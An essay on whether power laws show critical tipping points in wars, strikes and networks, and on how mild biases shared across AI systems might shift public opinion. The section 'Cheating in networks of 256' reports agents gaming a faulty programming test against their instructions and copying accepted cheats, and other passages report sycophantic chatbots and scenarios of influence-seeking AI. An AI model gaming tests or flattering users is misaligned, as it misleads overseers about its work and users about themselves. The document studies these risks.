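In *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007) showed that data can look like a power law on a log-log plot without following one. They drew 100 values each from a power law, an exponential distribution and a lognormal, in which the logarithms of the values follow a bell curve. All three samples looked roughly straight. Estimating the exponent α from the slope of the line can also give badly wrong results. When they fitted a line to a histogram of 10,000 artificial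 values with a true α of 2.5, they got 1.39 or 1.19, depending on how they grouped the values.

They recommend estimating the exponent from the n events of size xmin or more by

α = 1 + n / Σ ln(xᵢ / xmin).

For example, if five events have sizes 10, 20, 40, 80 and 160 and xmin is 10, the logarithms of size/xmin add up to 6.93, so α is 1 + 5/6.93, or about 1.72. The standard error is roughly (α − 1)/√n, which is 0.32 here, so five events are too few for a precise estimate. For the 10,000 artificial values, the formula gave an α of 2.50.

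The researchers choose xmin to minimize the gap between the data and the fitted curve. They then generate thousands of artificial data sets from the fitted power law and fit a new curve to each. The p-value is the share of artificial data sets that lie further from their own curves than the real data do from theirs, and the researchers reject the power law if it is 0.1 or less. They also check whether another distribution, such as the lognormal, fits the same events better.

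Of 24 data sets that other researchers had suspected of following power laws, 17 passed the p-value test. The table shows some of them.

| Sizes of | α | p-value | Power law or lognormal? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wars | 1.7 | 0.20 | Undecided |
| Terrorist attacks | 2.4 | 0.68 | Undecided |
| Bestselling books' sales | 3.7 | 0.66 | Undecided |
| US cities | 2.37 | 0.76 | Undecided |
| Forest fires | 2.2 | 0.05 | Lognormal fits better |
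| Earthquakes | 1.64 | 0.00 | Lognormal fits better |
| Word counts in *Moby-Dick* | 1.95 | 0.49 | Undecided |

Clauset and colleagues considered the power law truly convincing only for word counts, and even there the comparison with the lognormal was inconclusive. Forest fires and earthquakes, two of the natural events that people most often compare with sandpiles, failed the test for a power law. A power law that drops off faster at the largest sizes fit both much better.

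In a commentary in *Science*, Michael Stumpf and Mason Porter went further and wrote that the "overwhelming majority" of reported power laws had failed statistical testing. The Overcoming Bias post *Rah Power Laws* pointed out that in the paper they cited for this claim, 17 of 24 data sets passed. The post is right about the count, but passing the test means only that the data do not rule out a power law. Political scientists have found the same difficulty with government spending. *How to assess power law behavior using stochastic process methods* reports that a retest of public budget data found no unambiguous support for a power law.

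### Are social networks scale-free?

Researchers have also claimed to find power laws in networks. A network is scale-free if the share of members with k links follows a power law, so that a few hubs have an enormous number of links. These hubs resemble the hyperinfluentials that Watts and Dodds simulated. *Rare and everywhere* (Holme, 2019) traces the idea of scale-free networks to a 1999 paper by Albert-László Barabási and Réka Albert, who found the pattern in three very different networks. They explained it by preferential attachment, in which newcomers tend to link to members who already have many links.

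*Scale-free networks are rare* (Broido and Clauset, 2019) applied the method of the 2007 paper to 928 networks. Only 4 per cent met its strictest definition of scale-free, 10 per cent met the next strictest, and 49 per cent met none of its definitions. Social networks were at best weakly scale-free. The lognormal fitted better than the power law in 48 per cent of the networks and worse in 12 per cent, and neither fitted clearly better in the rest.

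One reply was that this test demands unrealistically pure power laws. Voitalov, van der Hoorn and colleagues (2018), in *Scale-Free Networks Well Done*, compare it to expecting Newton's laws to work on Earth as neatly as they do without friction. They use a looser definition, standard in statistics, that lets a slowly changing factor, such as a logarithm, multiply the power law. By this definition, 49 per cent of the undirected networks they studied had power laws. But the definition concerns infinitely large networks and allows any shape below a threshold that can be as large as one likes, so, as the researchers acknowledge, no test on a finite network can rule out such a power law. They instead checked whether three estimates of the exponent agreed, using a cut-off that they call completely arbitrary.

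In *True scale-free networks hidden by finite size effects* (2019), Serafino, Cimini and colleagues tested whether networks look similar at different sizes. They made copies a quarter, half and three-quarters as large by randomly removing members, then checked whether a single rescaled curve could describe the links in all of them. Of 185 networks, 27 per cent passed a strict version of the test, another 23 per cent passed a looser one, and half failed. Among the 39 social networks, 69 per cent failed.

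The findings of these studies conflict less than their titles suggest, partly because the studies define "scale-free" differently. Both studies that reported separate results for social networks found that most of these networks are not clearly scale-free. Some people have far more contacts than others, but that does not require a power law.

### Power laws without a critical state

Even a well-established power law would not show that a system is critical, because many non-critical processes also produce power laws. Physics World's *Pondering the power law* describes the opposing argument that if earthquakes and measles outbreaks share a power law, something about their dynamics must be similar. This reasoning works for phase transitions, such as the boiling of a liquid, where very different materials behave alike near the critical point.

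The simplest explanation of a power law without a tipping point is that effects are proportional to their causes, and the causes vary greatly in size. If a post's audience is proportional to its author's follower count, and follower counts follow a power law, then audience sizes follow a power law with the same exponent. Many of the largest cascades on Twitter were broadcasts of this kind.

Growth that stops at a random time can also produce a power law. Suppose a conflict grows by 10 per cent a month and has a 5 per cent chance of ending each month. The chance that it lasts n months is 0.95ⁿ, and by then it is 1.1ⁿ times its original size. The chance that it grows to at least x times its original size is therefore about x^(−0.54), which is a power law with an α of 1.54. The growth is self-reinforcing, but the large conflicts are just the ones that happened to last longer, and no critical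 level separates them from the small ones.

Random typing can also produce an approximate power law. If a monkey hits 26 letters and a space bar equally often, each extra letter makes any particular word 27 times rarer and multiplies the number of possible words by 26. The frequency of a word then falls roughly as its rank to the power −1.01, which corresponds to an α of about 1.99. The estimated α for *Moby-Dick*, the most convincing power law of the 24, was 1.95.

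Preferential attachment, in which members with many links gain more, involves positive feedback but does not need a critical point to produce a power law. Stumpf and Porter add that the sum of many heavy-tailed quantities, which occasionally take extreme values, generally has a power-law tail.

Neuroscientists have directly tested whether power laws show that a system is at a critical point. Researchers had recorded bursts of activity in groups of brain cells, found that their sizes and durations followed power laws with exponents near 1.5 and 2, and concluded that the brain operates at a critical point. Touboul and Destexhe (2015), in *Power-law statistics and universal scaling in the absence of criticality*, simulated a network of brain cells far from any critical point, where the effects of a disturbance faded within milliseconds. Burst sizes and durations still followed power laws, with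 exponents of 1.42 and 2.11, and both distributions easily passed the goodness-of-fit test. The same power laws appeared when they replaced the cells with random units that did not influence one another.

In one theoretical account, cells in a large network behave almost independently but share a firing rate that rises and falls. This shared rate resembles the common causes that can be mistaken for imitation. A power law is therefore compatible with criticality but would often appear without it, so finding one is only slight evidence that a system is critical.

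### The sizes of wars

Lewis Fry Richardson, a British scientist, showed in 1948 that the death tolls of wars from 1820 to 1945 followed a power law across five orders of magnitude. In 2003 the political scientist Lars-Erik Cederman built a simulation of competing states that produced a similar pattern, and explained it by self-organized criticality.

The 2007 paper's data on wars cover 115 conflicts between 1816 and 1980, with size measured as battle deaths relative to the populations of the countries involved. Only 70 were large enough to fall in the power-law part of the curve. The researchers found that lognormal data also typically passed the p-value test in samples of about 100 or fewer, so the wars' p-value of 0.20 is weak support for a power law.

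*Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (Clauset, Walter and colleagues, 2025), which Cederman also co-authored, explains the sizes of wars without a critical state. It estimates an α of 1.53 for wars between states with at least 7,061 battle deaths, which implies that about 1.6 per cent of such wars would be as deadly as the Second World War, which killed more than 16 million people in battle. Roughly half of the 95 wars between 1823 and 2003 were above the minimum, so the curve predicts about 0.8 wars on that scale, and the Second World War, though extreme, fits the pattern of other wars.

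To find out how wars become so large, the researchers divided each year's battle deaths by the previous year's, using data for 1946 to 2008. In civil wars, the number of deaths stayed the same from one year to the next 44 per cent of the time, partly because some sources spread a total evenly over several years. Otherwise, a war was about as likely to become 10 or even 100 times deadlier as to become that much less deadly. The researchers then simulated civil wars by drawing these yearly changes, starting sizes and durations at random, and the results matched the sizes of real civil wars. With more intense fighting, the model also closely matched the sizes of wars between states over the past 200 years. Without escalation, it could not produce wars as large as the real ones.

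The model does not fully explain why a few wars are enormous, because the yearly changes it uses are themselves heavy-tailed, and it leaves open why fighting sometimes intensifies so dramatically. But it does not require that any border incident could escalate into an enormous war. Large changes in the fighting can also have large causes. In Afghanistan, about 30,000 people a year died in battle while the Soviet Union fought US-armed rebels. After Soviet troops withdrew, the number fell to around 5,000.

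*On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019) finds that wars since 1823 fit a model in which their frequency and the distribution of their sizes stay constant, even though population, trade and weapons changed enormously. A self-organizing system that always returns to the same state could explain this, but opposing trends may also have cancelled out, as the paper suggests. The paper concludes that it is too early to tell whether efforts since 1945 to prevent large wars have worked.

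### Strike waves

Biggs used data on 341 strikes in Chicago from 1881 to 1886 to test the old comparison between strike waves and wildfires. The number of firms in each strike followed a power law with an α of about 1.92, so a strike that reached a given size had about a 53 per cent chance of at least doubling. Biggs also grouped strikes that began on consecutive days into waves, and found an α of 1.75 for the waves. The largest wave, in early May 1886, included 115 strikes and nearly 69,000 workers, but it fitted the same curve as the small ones. Strikes in Paris in the 1890s gave a similar result.

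Biggs judged the fit by R², which was 0.98 when he measured strike size by the number of firms. The 2007 paper warns that R² can be high even when data do not follow a power law. Biggs knew that any such curve would score well and compared the power law with a lognormal, which scored only 0.87. But when he measured size by the number of workers, the power law held only above 150 workers, a range that included about half of the strikes.

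In *The Distribution of Strike Size* (2023), Campolieti and Ramos examined strikes in France, the Netherlands, Canada and the United States, including Illinois strikes from the government report that Biggs used. They measured size by working days lost, which depends on how long a strike lasts as well as how many workers take part. Mixtures of two or three lognormals fitted the full range of sizes well. Among the largest strikes, a power law and a lognormal were almost indistinguishable. A mixture could arise if, for example, employers and unions of different sizes had different kinds of disputes.

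A power law in strikes also has at least two possible explanations. One is that discontent builds up to a critical point and a strike releases it, as in the sandpile. The other is that strikes are less common and shorter where they cost more, which involves no critical point. Campolieti and Ramos describe both but do not test which is right.

Biggs has better evidence than strike sizes that strikes spread. In Chicago, a new strike was more than twice as likely on a day after another had begun. Judging by economic and political conditions, 1886 should have been only an average year for strikes, and unemployment was still high. In *Positive feedback in collective mobilization*, Biggs argues that only workers' influence on one another can account for the size of the upsurge.

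However, the timing of the wave was partly due to a common cause. In 1884 a small federation of trade unionists chose 1 May 1886 as the day when the eight-hour working day should begin, which gave workers across the country a reason to strike at the same time even without copying each other. But the federation had little money or authority, and the number of people who joined surprised its own activists, so the episode remains a good candidate for a small push with a large effect. The power law adds little evidence for that interpretation, and Biggs says that the findings may not "prove" positive feedback.

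### Large events and small pushes

The sizes of many social events are heavy-tailed, whichever curve fits them best. The median war between states killed about 7,900 people in battle, so a government that planned for a typical war would be unprepared for the wars that cause most of the deaths. The choice between a power law and a lognormal matters more for estimating the chance of a war larger than any so far, because curves that look the same over past wars can give very different estimates for larger ones.

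A list of event sizes contains no information about what started each event. To show that small pushes cause large changes, researchers would also need to measure the pushes, including those that led to nothing. Most of the data behind these power laws lack these measurements.

Even a critical sandpile responds proportionally in the long run. Once it reaches its steady state, adding 2,000 grains causes on average twice as many topplings as adding 1,000, although it is very hard to predict which grain will start a large avalanche.

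## How large and how shared AI biases are

Researchers who study wars or strikes rarely know how large the initial push was. A push from AI systems is easier to measure, because researchers can ask many systems the same question thousands of times and then test how much the answers influence readers. Forecasting the collective effect requires both measurements, as well as knowing whether different systems are biased in the same direction.

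### What counts as mild and shared

Suppose unbiased AI assistants would favour regulation in half their essays on whether governments should regulate AI. An assistant that favours it in 47 of every 100 has a mild bias, which no single user could notice. A bias is shared when it runs in the same direction across many AI systems or many users' answers. If other assistants favour regulation in 53 of every 100 essays, the biases cancel out across the public, but not if nearly all of them favour it in 47.

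How well slants cancel depends on how closely they are correlated. If the slants of n equally popular assistants vary around zero with a standard deviation of σ, and the correlation between any two is ρ, the standard deviation of the average slant is

σ · √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n).

With ten assistants and a σ of 5 points, the standard deviation of the average slant is 1.6 points if the slants are independent and 3.7 if their correlation is 0.5. With a thousand assistants, the figures are 0.16 and 3.5, so adding more systems hardly reduces the spread once their slants are correlated. If most people use only two or three products, even independent slants cancel poorly.

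### The same wrong answers

The best measurements of how much AI models share biases come from exam questions, where researchers know which answers are wrong. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied language models on two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. For every pair of models, they counted how often both chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong.

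| Leaderboard | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected from random guessing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HELM | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 42% | 13% |

Random guessing is a weak baseline because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. People who fail the same question also often pick the same wrong option, though Kim and colleagues did not measure how often. But tempting answers can't explain how often some pairs of models agreed. A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company has publicly described a link between them.

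On the Hugging Face questions, agreement was about 7 percentage points higher for models from the same company and 8 points higher for models with the same basic architecture. Models of similar size also agreed more. More accurate models made more similar errors even when they came from different companies, so competition between leading companies may not produce much variety.

Agreement was even closer in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), where models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model, although at least one of the models was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions. Asking several assistants is therefore a weak check on any one of them.

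Shared judgements can also affect who gets opportunities. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each used a randomly chosen model to rank the same applicants for the same job and interviewed the top quarter. About 20 per cent of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3 per cent if each firm had ranked them at random. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuitable, so shared error doesn't explain the whole gap.

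### Similar answers to open questions

Questions without a right answer are closer to most social and political topics. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 models on 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a motto or a product description, and collected 50 answers to each request from every model. It scored the similarity of answers by turning each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The average similarity between answers from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair of models.

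Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) showed in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that these scores are hard to interpret, because two answers to the same request share a subject and a format and so look similar even when their ideas differ. Pairs of answers with different ideas had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, about the lower end of Jiang and colleagues' range. Of these pairs, 20 to 32 per cent scored above 0.8, the level the original paper had treated as a sign of convergence. Pairs in the original data passed that level two to three times as often, so some effect remained.

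Schaeffer and colleagues also used a model to label what time was compared to in 750 metaphors written by 15 newer models. About 80 per cent compared time to a river, as did 90 per cent of a set of the original answers. Answers about time were among the least varied across the 12 topics they tested, and changing the instructions reliably produced more varied answers. This suggests that models share a default answer that users can avoid with different instructions.

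Neither paper measured how much people's answers vary. Kim and colleagues cite Wenger and Kenett, who measured this on creative tasks and found that models' answers resembled one another much more than people's did.

Two other studies looked at political opinions directly. *IssueBench* (2025) used 2.49 million realistic requests for help writing about 212 political issues, and found "strikingly similar biases" across models on the vast majority of these issues. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues, 2026) estimated the leanings of nine models on 100 pairs of opposing positions. Most pairs of models had positively correlated leanings, and the correlations were stronger within a company's family of models than between companies. The political slants of current systems therefore probably cancel out only in part.

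A bias can also be shared without pushing everyone the same way. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* reports that Cheng and colleagues (2026) found that the leading AI systems commonly flatter their users, and that flattery made people less willing to take responsibility or repair a quarrel. This pushes most users in a quarrel in one direction, but flattery about politics would confirm whatever each user already thought, which might move left-wing and right-wing users further apart without changing the average view.

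### How far a slanted assistant moves its users

In an early experiment, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society (*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, 2023). Some had a writing assistant that the researchers had set up to argue for one side. The assistant affected both what people wrote and the views they reported in a survey afterwards.

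In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024), 299 American Democrats and Republicans talked freely with a liberal, conservative or neutral chatbot. In one task, participants acted as a mayor dividing money among four services, showed their plan to the chatbot and then revised it. People changed their plans most when the chatbot's political leaning was opposite to their own. The table gives the average change in each service's share of the money, in percentage points.

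| Service | Democrats with a conservative chatbot | Republicans with a liberal chatbot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Education | −5.7 | +5.0 |
| Welfare | −2.7 | +3.4 |
| Public safety | +3.0 | −6.6 |
| Veterans | +5.5 | −1.8 (not significant) |

These are substantial changes for a conversation that averaged about five exchanges, though people may change their minds about a pretend budget more easily than about a vote. In the other task, participants gave their opinions on obscure subjects such as covenant marriage, a form of marriage that is harder to dissolve. The slanted chatbots moved opinions further than the neutral one in five of eight comparisons. The neutral chatbot also made members of both parties more favourable to the subjects that liberals usually support. Fisher and colleagues suggest that party members have no settled view on such issues, but the neutral chatbot may also have had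 an unintended slant.

About 54 per cent of the people who talked to a slanted chatbot recognised its bias, and it influenced them about as much as it influenced those who did not. The researchers caution that their sample may have been too small to detect a difference. They measured opinions only right after the conversation.

*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, a larger study published in *Science Advances* in March 2026, tested AI autocomplete in two experiments with 2,582 people. Those who wrote with a slanted assistant moved towards its position. The topics included the death penalty, standardised testing and votes for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds* puts the average shift at about half a point on a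 1-to-5 scale, or an eighth of its range. Scientific American reports that most participants did not notice the bias or the change in their own views, and that warnings before or after the task did not reduce the effect.

All of these researchers deliberately biased their assistants. Fisher and colleagues told their chatbots which side to take on particular topics and used only one set of instructions, so their results do not show how the effect changes with the strength of the bias. A milder bias would presumably move people less, but not necessarily in proportion.

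Evidence on lasting effects comes from older media. Fisher and colleagues cite an estimate that Fox News, after its launch in 1996, persuaded 3 to 8 per cent of its viewers to vote Republican. Those viewers had chosen an openly partisan channel and could watch it every day, so the figure is a rough guide at best to the effect of a mild slant in a general-purpose assistant.

### Biases that go round a loop

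People can also pass their biases to AI systems, which then pass them back. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2025) reports experiments on this with 1,401 people. In one, participants judged whether a set of 12 faces looked more happy or more sad, then saw a biased AI system's answer. They changed their own answer 33 per cent of the time when the AI disagreed with them and 0.3 per cent of the time when it agreed. Interacting with biased AI increased the bias in people's own judgements more than interacting with other people did.

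The bias in such a loop grows without limit only if the feedback gain reaches 1. In a hypothetical example, an AI system doubles the bias in the human judgements it learns from, and its users take on a third of the system's bias. A bias of 3 points becomes 6 in the system and adds 2 to its users, a gain of about 0.67. After many rounds, the total bias would approach three times the original. If the system tripled the bias instead, the gain would be 1 and the bias would keep growing. The experiment did not follow the loop through repeated rounds of retraining.

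### Reach

Hundreds of millions of people now use AI to draft and refine text, according to *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026). AI-assisted writing is already common in politics, law, universities and business, and it differs from other writing in word choice, tone and rhetoric. Researchers can therefore estimate how many writers used AI by searching large collections of text, such as scientific abstracts, for words that AI uses unusually often.

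These counts measure how widely AI is used, not how much it changes beliefs. A scientist who uses an assistant to polish an abstract may adopt its vocabulary without changing any opinions. Widespread use makes a large total effect possible, but estimating that effect requires measuring how much each user's beliefs change.

AI-assisted text might matter even if it doesn't change its writers' beliefs, because it can change how readers perceive those writers' opinions. If assistants made most writers sound slightly more favourable to a policy than they were, readers could overestimate support for the policy and become more likely to back it themselves.

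### AI agents that influence one another

AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little human direction, increasingly work in groups. Experiments on these groups provide the clearest cases of nonlinear spread involving AI.

*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) adapted the naming game that Centola and colleagues had run with people. In groups of 24 copies of one model, agents met in random pairs and earned points for choosing the same letter. Each agent remembered only its last five meetings. Every group settled on a shared letter, and they chose some letters much more often than others, even when individual agents had no initial preference.

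With one model, agents at first chose Q and M about equally often. They almost always repeated their choice after a match and usually switched after a mismatch. But agents with a mixed history chose M more often, and by the third meeting they chose it about 56 per cent of the time. Later meetings reinforced this difference. The researchers then added agents that never changed their choice. Depending on the model and the letter, these agents had to make up 2 to 67 per cent of the population to overturn a convention, compared with about 25 per cent in the experiment with people.

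Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, found that larger groups made the outcome more certain. When copies of GPT-4o chose between two words, the favoured word won 63 per cent of runs in small groups and 100 per cent in large ones. Groups sometimes settled on the word that individual agents had initially disliked. Different models do not necessarily develop the same bias. Given the same test, two models settled on "her" and two on "his".

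De Marzo and colleagues measured the forces at work. They showed an agent the opinions of 49 others and asked which of two positions it supported. If m is the majority's lead, from −1 when everyone holds the second opinion to 1 when everyone holds the first, the chance of choosing the first was close to

P(m) = ½ · (1 + tanh[β(m + h)]),

where h is the model's own bias and β measures how strongly it follows the majority. This is Brock and Durlauf's model of social influence in other symbols, and β is the feedback gain when opinion is evenly split.

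The same individual bias can therefore have very different collective effects. Suppose agents choose the first opinion 55 per cent of the time when the group is evenly split. If β is 0.5, a group that starts evenly split settles at about 60 per cent holding the first opinion. If β is 2, it typically settles at about 98 per cent, although a small group may settle on the other opinion by chance.

When β is above 1 and the bias is weak enough, a group can also get stuck on an opinion its members would not choose by themselves. For a β of 2, h must be between −0.27 and 0.27. More than 60 per cent of the opinion pairs met the condition for one of Google's open models, and about 30 per cent did for GPT-5 mini. A strong bias can make a group harder to tip than a mild bias does. In one test, 35 stubborn agents joined 50 ordinary ones and changed the group's position on gender, and it did not change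 back when they left. On renewable energy, even 225 stubborn agents had only a temporary effect, because the model's own preference was too strong.

### Cheating in networks of 256

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied a behaviour with more practical importance, cheating on programming tests. Agents received programming problems with one faulty test that they could pass only by cheating, which their instructions forbade. In networks of 256 agents, each agent could see the previous code of six neighbours. Vaid planted one agent that always cheated and 64 that always submitted honest code.

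On the first problem, the share of agents who cheated rose from 11 to 30 per cent over four rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44 per cent of the time, compared with 2 per cent for the rest. But the planted cheater did not trigger all of this, because only six agents in each network could see the planted cheat, and the initial 11 per cent is about 21 of the 191 ordinary agents. In a separate experiment, 14 per cent of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test, which suggests another cause. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 submissions in the networks broke the rule.

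Vaid's smaller experiments are stronger evidence that agents copy one another, because they changed only what an agent saw. The table shows how often agents cheated, depending on how many cheats in a shared record were labelled as accepted.

| Model | No accepted cheats | One | Three |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

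Most of the effect comes from the first cheat, so many of these agents have a threshold of one. They may be learning a method as well as following a norm, since the cheat gives them code that passes when every honest solution fails. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Warnings from honest agents held cheating in the networks to 12 per cent, compared with 30 per cent without them.

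### How these groups differ from a society

The agents in each of these groups were copies of a single model, so they differed much less than people do, and less variation generally makes tipping easier. Cheating would probably spread less far in a network that mixed GPT-5.6 Luna with Claude Opus 5.5, because some agents would copy almost any accepted cheat and others would refuse.

The agents also had little information apart from one another's responses. De Marzo and colleagues' agents saw a list of opinions with no arguments and had no memory of their own earlier answers. In the naming game, matching a partner was the only way to earn points. People have long memories, families, jobs and other sources of information, and they often lose something by changing their minds. Most do not see a complete count of what everyone else thinks.

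These differences matter less for groups of AI agents at work. A software team of copies of one model that share a record of accepted code is much like Vaid's set-up, and one bad example could plausibly spread through it. De Marzo and colleagues found that larger models tended to follow the majority more strongly than smaller ones from the same family, so this risk may grow as models get larger.

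Flint Ashery and colleagues list mixed populations of people and AI agents as a subject for future research. Such populations would be more like a society that uses AI than groups of agents alone are.

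## Should mild shared AI biases be expected to have proportional effects?

No experiment has measured how a society responds when most of its members take advice from AI systems with the same slight bias. Writers on AI risk have still taken positions on this, usually while arguing about whether AI could do serious harm gradually. They mostly agree that small effects can add up, but disagree about how strongly one effect amplifies another and how well people would correct the resulting drift.

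### Published views of gradual harm

*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) describes a bias that nearly all AI systems might share. Trial and error makes a system better at goals people can measure quickly, such as persuading a voter, than at goals they can't, such as helping that voter decide whom to support. A police force that relied on such systems might reduce reported crimes without preventing crime. People would fix such problems for a while, until the whole arrangement became too complex for them to correct. Christiano thinks there might never be a moment when everybody agrees that things have gone wrong.

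In the second half of the post, Christiano expects that AI systems that seek influence for themselves could cause a "rapid phase transition", perhaps during a war or a cyberattack, in which failures in some automated systems set off failures in others. He therefore predicts both slow accumulation and sudden collapse, from different causes. A mild slant in AI systems' answers is closer to the slow kind.

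Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that small improvements in AI could weaken people's influence over the economy, culture and the state. As companies and governments come to depend less on human work, they have less reason to serve human interests, and a shift in one domain makes shifts in the others easier. Kulveit and colleagues leave open whether this process has critical thresholds, but *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as non-linear, because small disruptions weaken society's resilience until a critical event causes a catastrophe. This is a definition of the risk, not evidence that mild biases would behave that way.

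Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, replies to Kulveit and colleagues and to a similar scenario by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh. Jedlička mainly objects that these scenarios include only positive feedbacks. They leave out the opposition that new technology has often provoked, and the differences in law and institutions that would make AI spread unevenly between countries. One example of opposition is the Luddites, English textile workers who broke power looms in 1811 and 1812. The example is awkward because, as Jedlička acknowledges, such revolts often had only a short-lived direct impact. Jedlička does not expect smooth change either. Opposition might grow quietly for years and then break out suddenly, in which case the jump would come from the reaction to AI rather than from AI itself.

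The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare it to electricity, which took decades to raise productivity because factories first had to reorganise around it. They cite a finding that 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. They still expect serious harm, including entrenched bias, greater inequality and less social trust, with AI amplifying existing instabilities. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they add that a technology's social effects are hard to predict, citing the harm from flattering chatbots, which surprised most observers, and the election manipulation that many had predicted but that had not materialised.

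The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, replies in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) that the most aggressive adopters set the pace of adoption. Hospitals may take years to approve a prediction tool, but the group cites a study in which 76 per cent of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Hours of use can also understate AI's influence, since an official could get a tariff formula from a single session. The group adds that growth can be continuous and still extremely fast. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) also accepts that impacts may be gradual, but only at first.

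Most of the debate over *AI as Normal Technology* concerns speed, which is separate from proportionality. A bias that takes 30 years to spread could still tip a society, while one that reaches everybody within a month could have an effect proportional to its size. Slow diffusion matters here mainly because it limits how many decisions AI affects and gives people more time to notice a problem.

### The forecast as a calculation

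If effects are proportional, a forecast needs only three quantities:

total shift = share of decisions affected × average shift in those decisions × social multiplier.

If AI advice affects 40 per cent of decisions on some question and makes the people it reaches 2 percentage points more likely to choose one side, the direct effect across all decisions is 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 percentage points. Imitation then multiplies this effect by 1/(1 − feedback gain).

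| Feedback gain | Total shift if AI moves decisions by 2 points | Total shift if AI moves decisions by 4 points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| 0.3 | 1.1 | 2.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 3.2 |
| 0.9 | 8.0 | 16.0 |

Most measured social multipliers are between 1 and 3, so the smaller bias would shift opinion by a total of 0.8 to 2.4 points. The last row overstates the effect, because the gain falls as opinion moves away from an even split. In Brock and Durlauf's model of social influence, the shifts would be 7.4 and 13.0 points.

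The share of decisions that AI affects is even more uncertain than the multiplier. If it were 3.5 per cent, the top of the range that Narayanan and Kapoor cite for working hours, the direct effect would be 0.07 points instead of 0.8. That range is from 2024, and hours are a poor guide to decisions, but the difference shows how much the effect depends on that share. The average shift is also uncertain, and a 2-point slant in an assistant's answers would normally move decisions by less than 2 points because people do not always follow advice.

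### Why a proportional effect can still matter

Human advisers' errors partly cancel out. If 1,000 advisers each err by about 2 points in a random direction, their average error is about 2/√1,000, or 0.06 points. If they all adopt the same assistant's 2-point slant, the average error is 2 points, about 32 times as large.

Some AI models have opposing slants. Jedlička notes that Elon Musk and his company xAI have promoted their chatbot, Grok, as "anti-woke", and that some Chinese models refuse politically sensitive questions. Such differences probably offset one another most on openly contested subjects. They are less likely to offset a slant nobody has noticed, because no company has a reason to advertise the opposite slant.

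Small shifts can also accumulate. If each year's use of AI moved opinion by another 0.8 points and none of it faded, the total would be 8 points after ten years. If a fifth of the accumulated shift faded each year, the total would be about 3.6 points and would eventually level off at 4, where the yearly loss equals the yearly gain. Or a constant slant might move people once and then keep them there, so that the total never exceeds the first year's 0.8. Experiments that measure opinions immediately after a conversation can't distinguish between these cases.

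On the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano guessed that the risk of failing to align AI makes the future 10 or 20 per cent worse in expectation, and said that it would not take many losses of that size to use up the future's potential. Christiano was discussing a few very large failures, but the arithmetic also applies to mild ones. If 50 separate problems each removed 2 per cent of the remaining value, about 36 per cent would be left.

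A slight shift in votes can reverse the result of a referendum. Suppose support for proposals in many referendums ranges evenly from 40 to 60 per cent, and a shared bias lowers support by 0.8 points. Proposals that would have won with between 50 and 50.8 per cent now fail, which is 4 per cent of all the proposals. A bias of 1.6 points would defeat 8 per cent. The number of reversed results is proportional to the bias, as with the commuters who gave up driving at different petrol prices. But this holds only on average across many referendums, and a small bias could still decide a single important one.

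### People who become more alike

The best reason to doubt the forecast is that AI might change the conditions on which it depends. One condition is that people's private inclinations differ enough, because in Brock and Durlauf's model the gain rises as those inclinations become more similar. If the strength of social influence (J) is 3, narrowing the spread of inclinations (s) from 1 to 0.7 raises the gain at an even split from 0.75 to 1.07. A population that had been stable at 50 per cent would then settle at about 28 or 72 per cent, and a slight shared bias could determine which.

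Even narrowing the spread from 1 to 0.9 raises the gain to 0.83 and the social multiplier from 4 to 6, so the same direct effect produces a 50 per cent larger total shift. If many people ask the same few assistants for arguments, their opinions could plausibly converge this much. However, the existing evidence is about how similar the models' answers are, and users can read similar answers and still disagree with them. Assistants that flatter users might instead widen the spread. Convergence also has less effect on questions that are already mostly settled. At 10 per cent adoption, the gain in the narrower population is only about 0.39.

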